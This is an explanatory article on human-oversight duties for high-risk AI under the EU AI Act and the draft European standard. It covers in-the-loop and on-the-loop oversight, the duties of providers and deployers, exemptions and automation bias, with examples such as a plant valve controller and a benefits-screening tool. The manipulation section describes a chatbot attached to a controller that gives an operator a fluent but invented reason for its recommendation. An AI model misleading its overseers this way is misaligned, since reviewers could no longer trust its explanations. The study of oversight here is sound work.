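# Human oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems in voluntary standards and regulation

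## What human oversight means and which AI systems it applies to

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people monitor the system in use and can disregard, override, reverse or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires these arrangements for systems it classes as high-risk. Various standards and other laws contain similar provisions where an AI error could injure people or deprive them of their rights. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital or plant operator. The reviewer is the person in the deployer's organisation who watches the system or checks its output.

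A reviewer's role can vary greatly, even with one AI tool in one control room. At its Yokkaichi plant in Japan, ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators still adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article sponsored by the equipment maker Yokogawa, describes how the two companies gave this job to an AI. They trained it on a simulator of the column using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. For six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that the AI moved the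 valves itself, within fixed limits. The plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks (automatic trips for dangerous readings) stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off. In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) credits it with using 40% less steam than manual control.

"A human oversees it" would be a fair description of both periods, but it could mean that somebody approves each setting before a valve moves, or that somebody watches the level on a screen, ready to take over. It could also mean that an engineer reads last week's log on Monday, or only that someone once decided how far the AI may open a valve. The chance of catching a bad setting in time is different in each case.

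### In the loop and on the loop

Oversight is usually called "human in the loop" when no decision takes effect until a person acts on it, and "human on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The Yokkaichi operators were in the loop for six months and on the loop afterwards.

People use both terms loosely. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the term "loop" to control engineering, where information runs from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the machinery. Most systems that support decisions have no such return path, and in their view "human in the loop" has become a reassuring label that does not specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether intervening makes a difference.

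In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) keep the terms but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop, or constitutive, if the process cannot produce any decision without them. A person is on the loop, or corrective, if the process carries on by default but they could have prevented, changed or overridden the result. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch. The operator at Yokkaichi was in the loop for the first six months, when the AI's recommendations would not have been carried out without one, and on the loop in the second period, when the valves would have kept moving anyway.

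An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts "if the human approves" only one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto, so the second looks just slightly more automated. Baum and Laux see the human's role in the two cases as different in kind, because if the human doesn't respond, the first computer does not act and the second proceeds. A compulsory signature is therefore always a gate, even when signing has become routine.

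Switches also differ in when they take effect. An operator at the console can stop the valve movement in progress, while an engineer who reads the logs once a week can only change how the AI behaves later. According to Baum and Laux, setting the AI's limits in advance also counts as oversight, provided that someone can revise them in light of how the system behaves; otherwise, the limits are just part of the design.

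Baum and Laux argue that a gate, which lets nothing through without a human act, can protect less well than a switch, which lets a person intervene from outside the process. A gate guarantees that a person takes part, but not that they exercise judgement. If a system needs one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators could type in all 96 a day without looking, and they would still be a necessary step in each one. Baum and Laux's definition of oversight requires a person who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. Someone who meets that standard from outside the process may well catch errors that an operator who approves everything would miss. They also argue that a perfunctory gate might be enough to escape the EU's General Data Protection Regulation's restriction on decisions "based solely on automated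 processing", given its wording, whereas the AI Act requires oversight to be effective.

This argument compares a good switch with a bad gate, but the reverse comparison is just as easy to make. A careful operator who approves each setting would stop a bad one that a bored operator at a monitoring screen would let reach the column. Baum and Laux concede that moving people from the gate to the switch may make their job harder, because they have to stay alert to a process they no longer take part in. The argument therefore supports only the narrower, though still useful, conclusion that a person's position in the process does not determine whether they protect anyone. Their preparation, information and authority matter at least as much.

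The Act also requires more than a way to stop a system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* generally forbids the deployer to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Often one person has to do both jobs. During the six-month trial, the operators entered the settings and were also best placed to notice the AI behaving oddly. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because running a process makes people familiar with it but takes away some of their critical distance. They suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level, who looks for patterns across many decisions, or designing the system to show the operator where an independent benchmark gives a different result.

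### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes into that class.

The first route to high-risk status is through product-safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives an example similar to the valve case, an AI system that predicts runaway pressure in pressure equipment and triggers a shutdown.

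The second route is a list of uses. Annex III names eight areas, and the Act specifies which uses count within each. *High-risk AI systems*, an outline by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists biometrics and critical infrastructure first. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network. A provider can exempt its system from this route by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

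If a plant in Europe used the valve tool, it would probably not be high-risk under Annex III, whose infrastructure entry covers things like road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, not rubber-ingredient plants. Whether it is high-risk under Annex I depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed that term in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a system that solely optimises performance does not qualify. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its purpose.

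The valve tool is meant to save steam and keep the product on specification. Whether the Act's oversight rules cover it would depend on what the worst valve setting could do and on whether the tool is part of a regulated product. At Yokkaichi the interlocks work independently of the AI, which suggests that a bad setting would be more likely to spoil a batch or trip the plant than to hurt someone. If so, the rules would cover the neighbouring tool that triggers the shutdown but not the valve tool.

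Having a person involved can help take a system out of the high-risk class. In draft guidelines, the European Commission excludes a tool that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because the tool takes no action itself and only adds to the operator's options. But the draft classes as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, and it is hard to see a firm line between the two. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

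The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Under the Omnibus, the rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law.

### Law, harmonised standards and voluntary frameworks

Three kinds of document tell companies how to arrange human oversight, and ignoring them has very different consequences.

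The AI Act is binding law. Once its high-risk rules apply, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the penalty article that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. For mid-sized companies, the Digital Omnibus changed the maximum to the lower of the two amounts.

The Act sets out what oversight must achieve but leaves most of the engineering open. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, fill in that detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among ten areas for standards under the AI Act. Using these standards is voluntary, but a provider that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the legal requirements unless they can prove otherwise. According to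 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement. A provider that doesn't use the standard must show by its own means that its system complies, and the fines above still apply if the system does not.

Companies face no penalty under the Act for ignoring purely voluntary frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A customer may still require ISO/IEC 42001 by contract, and following it may improve a company's oversight. But it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, because the Commission considers that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. The Commission has asked for a separate European standard.

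### Automation bias and manipulation

A reviewer with the right position, the right training and a working stop button can still let a bad decision through because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

The first is following wrong advice. Suppose a level sensor on the column begins to plug and reads too low. The AI relies only on that sensor, so it recommends settings that raise the level further. The operator could check a second gauge, but the tool has been right for months, so the operator enters the settings without checking.

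The second problem is that an operator can miss what the system failed to flag. Suppose a heat exchanger is slowly fouling, but the AI receives no measurement that would reveal it and so gives no warning. An operator who adjusted the valves every 15 minutes might have noticed the column responding sluggishly, but that operator now looks at the column only when the AI raises an alert. Requiring the operator's signature does not help here, because the system has proposed nothing to sign.

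People who work in process plants recognise both. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at the chemical company Dow, worries about operators who carry out an AI adviser's recommendation without knowing why the unit is underperforming. The human-factors engineer Dave Strobhar recalls two operators working with conventional automatic control. One saw that a broken fan belt would lead the controller to cut the feed, and adjusted it in time to hold the rate steady during the repair. The other had a feed cut on the same type of unit and could explain only that the controller had made it. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem is.

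Manipulation of reviewers means misleading or pressuring them into approving or ignoring something. It can come from the AI system, its design, an outsider or an employer. In the plugged-sensor example, suppose the operator does have doubts and asks a chatbot attached to the controller why the level needs to rise. The chatbot might give a fluent but invented reason. Heiko Claussen of the software company AspenTech warns of this risk in *Chemical Processing*, saying that a language model asked to explain a controller would be "just making up something". The screen might accept a recommendation with one click but require a written justification for refusing it. An intruder might have altered the readings on the second gauge. A shift manager might have let operators know that they will have to explain themselves if they override the AI too often.

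In the automation-bias version, the operator stopped checking without any outside pressure. In the manipulation versions, the operator was checking, or would have been, but an outside influence made the check fail. The chatbot example shows that this can happen without anyone intending it. In every version, the control system's log would contain one recommendation and one acceptance. A reminder to stay sceptical could help the operator who had stopped checking, but it would do little for one who was already sceptical and got a false answer, or one who feared the shift manager. The one-click screen is a mixed case because it makes an existing habit easier to indulge.

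## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign suitable people to do so. Neither article sets a share of errors that these people must catch.

Suppose a city's benefits office buys an AI system that reads applications for housing support and recommends approval or refusal. The system is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The software company is the provider and the city is the deployer. The reviewer is the caseworker who reads each recommendation and signs the decision.

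### What the provider must build

Article 14 first requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". An interface that showed the caseworker only the word "refuse" and a signature box would almost certainly fall short, but one that put the reasons in a menu nobody opens is harder to judge.

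Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. Those requirements apply in their own right, so a provider cannot sell a badly trained model and rely on caseworkers to correct it. If the other safeguards work, the errors that reach caseworkers will be those that earlier checks missed, and they are unlikely to be obvious.

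The aim also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Approving files without reading them is predictable human behaviour. If the provider's instructions call for a person to examine each recommendation, there is a good argument that unread approval is foreseeable misuse and that the provider has to design with it in mind. No court can have ruled on this point, because the rules do not apply yet.

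Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify all of these measures before sale. It can build them into the system where technically feasible, for example by displaying the documents behind each recommendation. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a limit on how many files one caseworker handles in a day. The provider may use either kind or both, so it could try to leave nearly all the measures to deployers, though the design duty in paragraph 1 limits this.

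Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable a reviewer to do:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure

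The caseworker could override the tool's recommendation on any file. The stop button suits this tool less well. What counts as a safe state depends on what the system was doing. Halting a recommendation tool leaves applications waiting, which harms nobody in the next hour but may leave some applicants unable to pay their rent at the end of the month. Stopping an AI system that shuts down overheating pressure equipment could remove the protection itself.

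The item on automation bias is the weakest of the five, since a person can be aware of a bias and still act on it. The whole paragraph covers what the provider must make possible, and it does not oblige the caseworker to override anything.

The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act does not specify whether a provider may drop one of the five entirely or only scale it down, how well a caseworker must understand a model that its own developers cannot fully explain, or whether someone with 90 seconds per file is able to override it. One argument for this looseness is that a single article has to cover both a benefits tool and a pressure shutdown, and a detailed rule written for one could be useless or dangerous for the other. But the provider decides first what is appropriate, and for most Annex III uses no outside body checks that decision before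 the system goes on sale. According to the European Union's explanatory text in the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside assessment bodies deal with.

### The two-person check

Paragraph 5 is far more specific and requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their bodily features with a database. The provider's measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have confirmed it. These people must confirm the match "separately", which should rule out a colleague who merely countersigns, but the paragraph does not require the deployer to hide each person's conclusion from the other until both have looked. In Baum and Laux's terms, the check is a gate, and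 it is the only one that Article 14 prescribes.

The check does not cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. If the same gate also searched for the face in a criminal database, it would count as remote identification, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

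The European Commission's text of Article 14 includes a large exception to the two-person requirement. Systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt, but only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can deprive someone of their liberty or their chance of refuge.

Article 26 requires police who use an AI system to search recorded material for a particular suspect or convicted person to get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. The exception is a first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. One officer's confirmation might satisfy this last rule, which would make it much weaker than a requirement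 for two separate checks.

### What the deployer must do

The deployer learns much of the provider's thinking only through the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, circumstances that could lower that accuracy, foreseeable risks and the oversight measures, including any technical help with interpreting the output. "When appropriate", they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups. This could be the most useful page for the benefits office. If the tool often misjudges self-employed applicants because their income varies, a caseworker who knows this can check those files more carefully. But the instructions only have to be comprehensible to the deployer, which is an organisation, so it is up to the city whether the caseworker sees that page.

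The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the city to use the system according to those instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Each is needed, because a well-trained caseworker may still require a manager's approval to depart from a recommendation, or may have the authority on paper but no time to use it. The article does not set a minimum number of training hours or a maximum caseload. Deployers may decide how to organise their staff to carry out the measures the provider has indicated, so oversight is likely to be weak if the provider's instructions lack detail.

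The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked about this duty tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can establish who has the job, but it is poor evidence of training and no evidence of whether anyone has ever overridden the system.

The deployer must also monitor the system in operation. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. A caseworker can override a single wrong refusal, but the city, as deployer, must act if wrong refusals keep coming. The city will notice the pattern only if someone combines what individual caseworkers see, and Article 26 does not specify who should do that.

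When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Act treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the internal-governance rules in financial law.

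The table sets out the main duties side by side.

| Matter | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk status | Classifies the system; documents and registers any exemption it relies on | Can look up a claimed exemption in the EU database |
| Design | Makes effective oversight possible, including through the interface | Uses the system according to the instructions |
| Oversight measures | Builds in what is feasible and identifies what the deployer should add | Carries out the added measures with its own staff |
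| Reviewers | Enables the five abilities in Article 14 | Appoints people with competence, training, authority and support |
| Information | Writes the instructions for use | Tells workers, and people whom the decisions concern, that it uses the system |
| Remote biometric identification | Provides measures that ensure two separate confirmations | Waits for both before acting, unless an exception applies |
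| Data and logs | Explains how to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months; checks that input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Problems in use | Monitors the system after sale | Monitors, reports and, where there is a risk, suspends use |

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. If the city used a general-purpose chatbot to assess benefit claims, and the maker had not offered it for high-risk uses, the city would have changed the chatbot's intended purpose and would take on the provider's duties, including the design duty in Article 14. The Digital Omnibus requires the original maker to help in such cases, for instance by disclosing the system's known limitations and the ways it fails. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

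### When a listed system escapes the rules

The exemption from Annex III is in Article 6(3), and it rests on the idea that some systems do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. In the European Commission's text of the article, a system qualifies if its provider intends it to do any one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
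- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is "proper human review"
- prepare for an assessment

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, are the fullest official account of what these conditions mean. Article 6 required guidelines by 2 February. According to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have adopted one. The final text will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but market authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

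The draft interprets the conditions narrowly. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates is a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves a judgement about them. A tool that checks finished work may flag contradictions in it but may not propose a materially different result. A tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions is preparatory, whereas one that produces a specific recommendation on the case plays "a decisive role" and remains high-risk.

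The official still makes the decision in both cases, but the Commission treats the recommendation as decisive, which is sensible if people tend to follow recommendations. The city therefore cannot exempt its housing tool by pointing to the caseworker's signature.

The European Commission's draft sets a general rule for Annex III that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose. A provider therefore cannot lower a system's classification simply by requiring a person to take part. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The grid-warning tool that the draft excludes does not fit this rule neatly, because the Commission relied partly on the fact that the tool only adds to the operator's options.

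Under the condition on decision patterns, the quality of human review helps determine whether the Act's high-risk duties apply at all. Suppose the benefits office buys a second tool, which compares finished eligibility decisions with similar past cases and flags those that look inconsistent. An official may then reopen a flagged case. The draft exempts the tool from the high-risk class only if the official's review is "meaningful and comprehensive". The official must weigh the flag together with the elements that went into the original decision, and the tool must supply information about the discrepancy as well as the flag. If the provider intends officials to change whatever the tool flags without such a review, the tool does not qualify for the exemption.

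The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it also treats human review as part of the reason for exempting the pattern-detecting tool from that requirement. The exemption removes the deployer's obligations too, so the city would no longer have to give these officials training, authority or support under Article 26, even though the exemption depends on their doing the review properly. Because classification depends on what the provider intends, a provider could describe careful review in its documents while its customers click through the flags without checking them.

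Some checks limit the use of this exemption. The provider must still document and register it, although the Digital Omnibus has shortened the registration entry. An authority can reclassify the system, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. This excludes many tools in hiring, credit and benefits, because profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as work performance, health or economic situation. In the draft's example, a tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting one decision system into several harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together. However, none of these checks requires the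 benefits office to review its flags well.

### Dates, older systems and AI literacy

The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not yet binding. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, largely because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had so far published one standard, on quality management.

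What the Act requires for Annex I products may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the Act does. In those cases it may limit the provider's duties, including those in Article 14. The list of duties it may limit does not include the deployer's duties in Article 26.

The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would be the natural place to explain "as appropriate and proportionate" and "necessary support". The Omnibus sets no date for these guidelines. The Commission confirms in the general part of its draft on classification that it will issue guidance on the requirements and duties separately. The draft contains little about oversight beyond confirmation that it is compulsory for high-risk systems.

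Many high-risk systems already in use will stay outside the rules for longer, because the Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this exemption to whole models, not just individual units. If a company sells one unit of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged model for years without meeting the new requirements. The exemption is for "operators", a term that includes deployers, so an employer using that tool would apparently not have to appoint a competent reviewer under Article 26 either.

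The effect of this depends on what counts as a significant change. Providers update software often, and a retrained model might well qualify, but a company would have a reason to describe its updates as minor. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, so the benefits office could not keep using its old tool indefinitely without complying.

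Some parts of the Act already apply, including its ban on certain manipulative AI and its other prohibitions. The AI literacy duty in Article 4 also applies, and it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, whatever the risk. Until July 2026, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Omnibus now requires them only to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers explained that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most.

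In December 2026, this is the closest the Act comes to requiring the benefits office to train its caseworkers. An introductory course might satisfy it, even if nobody checked afterwards whether the caseworkers could spot a wrong recommendation. The Omnibus left the stronger requirement of competence and training in Article 26 unchanged, but that requirement does not apply until the new dates.

### Penalties

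Providers and deployers can both be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching their oversight duties. The list of duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* includes the deployer's duties in Article 26. It covers system design indirectly, through Article 16, which requires providers to make their high-risk systems comply with requirements such as Article 14. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. For a mid-sized company with a turnover of €100 million, the limit would be €3 million, because the lower of the two figures now applies to such firms. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies, such as cities, can be fined.

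National authorities will enforce most of this. The Commission's AI Office is responsible instead when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and Annex I products. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make such a company comply with its decisions.

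The fines apply to organisations, not to a caseworker who signs a wrong refusal, because the caseworker is neither a provider nor a deployer. The wrong refusal does not by itself prove that the city broke Article 26. An authority would have to show that the city assigned oversight to someone without the necessary competence, training or authority, failed to support them, or neglected another duty, such as monitoring the system.

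## The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must be able to act, how many files one caseworker can handle, or what a provider should do about automation bias. The European standard meant to answer such questions, prEN 18229-3:2026, is still a draft, as the "pr" in its number indicates, so it gives no presumption of conformity yet.

The draft is also not free to read. The German standards institute DIN sells it from €105.20, but the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free. The list gives only the headings for about 15 pages of requirements, so the wording of the clauses discussed below is not public. A heading shows that the draft covers a subject, but not how strict the clause is or whether it is a requirement or guidance.

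Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a free guideline on Article 14 that gives concrete measures. It came from a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under a regulator's supervision, and it is meant to help companies until the European standards are ready. The guideline is not binding, and its measures are not the text of the draft standard.

### How a draft becomes a harmonised standard

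The process starts with a request from the European Commission that specifies the legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join it through their national bodies. The Commission says its officials attend meetings to check that drafts match the Act, but do not write the drafts.

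A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. A formal vote on a revised text normally follows, and then CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then assesses the published text against the Act. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to cite the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

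The European Commission's request ties the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. These include the provider's design duties under Article 14, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. The benefits office in the earlier example therefore could not rely on the presumption to show that its caseworkers are competent.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been through the whole process. Its draft went to enquiry in October 2025, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 and made the standard applicable. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, and as of early December it appears to be the only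 one.

The oversight draft is at a much earlier stage. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British version for comment to 30 July 2026. The German version followed on 7 August, and DIN accepted comments until 7 October. Neither DIN nor CEN-CENELEC appears to have announced whether the national bodies approved the draft or what changes they wanted. If the draft takes as long as EN 18286 did from enquiry to citation, the presumption of conformity would begin in about August 2027, four months before the high-risk rules first apply.

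### The decision to speed up the work

In October 2025, with the standards already late, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for information and final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the draft would skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would go into the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication.

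The objection is that this weakens the consensus on which European standards are supposed to be based. Suppose a patients' group persuades its national body that the clause on overloaded reviewers is too weak. The committee could normally strengthen the clause before the formal vote. Under the faster procedure, if enough other national bodies approve the draft, CEN and CENELEC publish the clause as it is and the group has to wait for the second edition. Meanwhile, providers could gain a presumption of conformity from the first edition if the Commission cites it. The announcement does not name the six drafts, so it is unclear whether the oversight standard is among them.

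CEN-CENELEC defends the decision as exceptional and temporary. It points out that the working groups still see each draft, that the enquiry remains open to everyone, and that JTC 21 has had wider participation than any earlier European work on AI standards. This is a reasonable answer about who can comment, but it does not address comments that come too late to change the first edition. But waiting leaves each provider without a standard, so each has to work out alone what "appropriate and proportionate" oversight means, and a small company may do that badly.

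The argument over openness continues. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Risk scenarios, reaction time and overload

The draft's requirements begin with risk management, and the first headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and selecting and documenting measures. It makes sense to consider the timeframe before selecting measures, because the time available determines what a person can usefully do.

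If an AI system misjudges the pressure in a vessel, the operator may have only seconds to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. An alarm 30 seconds before the vessel bursts is useless to someone who needs a minute to work out what it means. A caseworker using the housing tool may have several days before the refusal letter goes out. A provider that writes down these times can see that the pressure vessel needs an automatic shutdown, while the caseworker needs a good explanation on the screen.

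The draft has a separate clause for "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so it apparently allows for systems in which nobody could step in quickly enough. The heading doesn't indicate what the provider must do instead. A strict clause might require fixed limits on the AI's actions, independent protection like the interlocks at Yokkaichi, and a person to examine every trip afterwards. A lax clause might require only a note in the file that intervention was infeasible. The German engineering association VDE, in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), interprets the Act itself as requiring built-in constraints that the system cannot override. If that is right, the Commission would find it hard to approve the lax version.

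Of all the headings, that of the next clause, "Overload and conflict", comes closest to suggesting a limit on caseload. A caseworker who reviews 300 files in seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each, which is too little for careful review even with better training. A useful clause would require the provider to estimate how long a proper check takes and how many alerts or files one person can therefore handle. "Conflict" is harder to interpret. It could refer to two reviewers giving the system opposite instructions, or to one reviewer facing two alarms at once.

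The last heading in this group, "Review of oversight assignments", presumably means checking periodically that the right people still have the job. One good time to check is when a new version changes the data or the model. In its example of an insulin pump, AESIA's guideline calls for special attention to training whenever this happens. A doctor who has learned where the old model goes wrong may look for errors in the wrong places after an update.

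### Three kinds of measure

The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

In retrospective review, a person examines what the system has already done. A supervisor at the benefits office, for example, might search last month's refusals for patterns. This requires good records, and AESIA recommends logging both the action the system proposed and the one the person took. The supervisor could use this log to work out how often caseworkers depart from the recommendation. If they accepted all of the last 5,000 recommendations, either the tool is excellent or the caseworkers aren't reading the files, and the supervisor would have to open some files to find out which.

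In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the system flags a possible problem. This saves attention but works only if the system detects its own errors. AESIA's pump example partly addresses this by letting the patient raise an alert too. A patient who feels faint after a dose can report a problem that the pump's sensors may miss.

In continuous monitoring, a person follows the system while it runs, as the operators did in the second period at Yokkaichi. This offers the best chance of stopping harm in progress, provided the person is still paying attention after hours of nothing happening.

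None of these three headings obviously describes a caseworker who approves each recommendation before it takes effect, though the clauses under them may well cover it. This arrangement is common, and AESIA's guideline usually recommends it for high-risk systems, with a human in the loop who validates each action even if there are many. The guideline advises against "on the loop" oversight, by which it means reversing fully automated actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to undo.

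Both of AESIA's examples use approval in advance. In one, a public official checks the amount of aid proposed for each family against the family's economic and social information. In the other, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose before the patient fills the pump. This works when the patient fills the pump by hand, but a doctor could not approve every dose if the pump adjusted it every few minutes, and AESIA's general preference would help little there. The draft starts from the time available, so it handles both kinds of pump better.

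### What the provider may leave to the deployer

The draft has three clauses on oversight measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. They cover the conditions and documentation for such measures, "limitations on residual risk", and specifications for notifications that the deployer implements.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its own controls. A limit on it could stop a software company from selling a tool with a known, serious fault and telling caseworkers to watch out for it. How firm this limit is depends on who decides how much risk is acceptable. The companion draft on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope clause in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If the oversight draft relies on those criteria, the provider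 will in effect set its own limit.

prEN 18228, however, contains a hierarchy of risk control. In product safety, such hierarchies normally put safer design first, protective devices second, and warnings and training last. If prEN 18228 follows that pattern, a provider would have to explain why it relied on a caseworker's vigilance when it could have fixed the model.

AESIA's guideline gives the deployer a larger role. The deployer chooses whether people approve each action or only review actions later, and the provider builds the mechanisms for either. A benefits office, for example, knows its staffing better than the provider does, but it may know much less about where the model fails. It also has a budget reason to choose the arrangement that needs fewer caseworkers.

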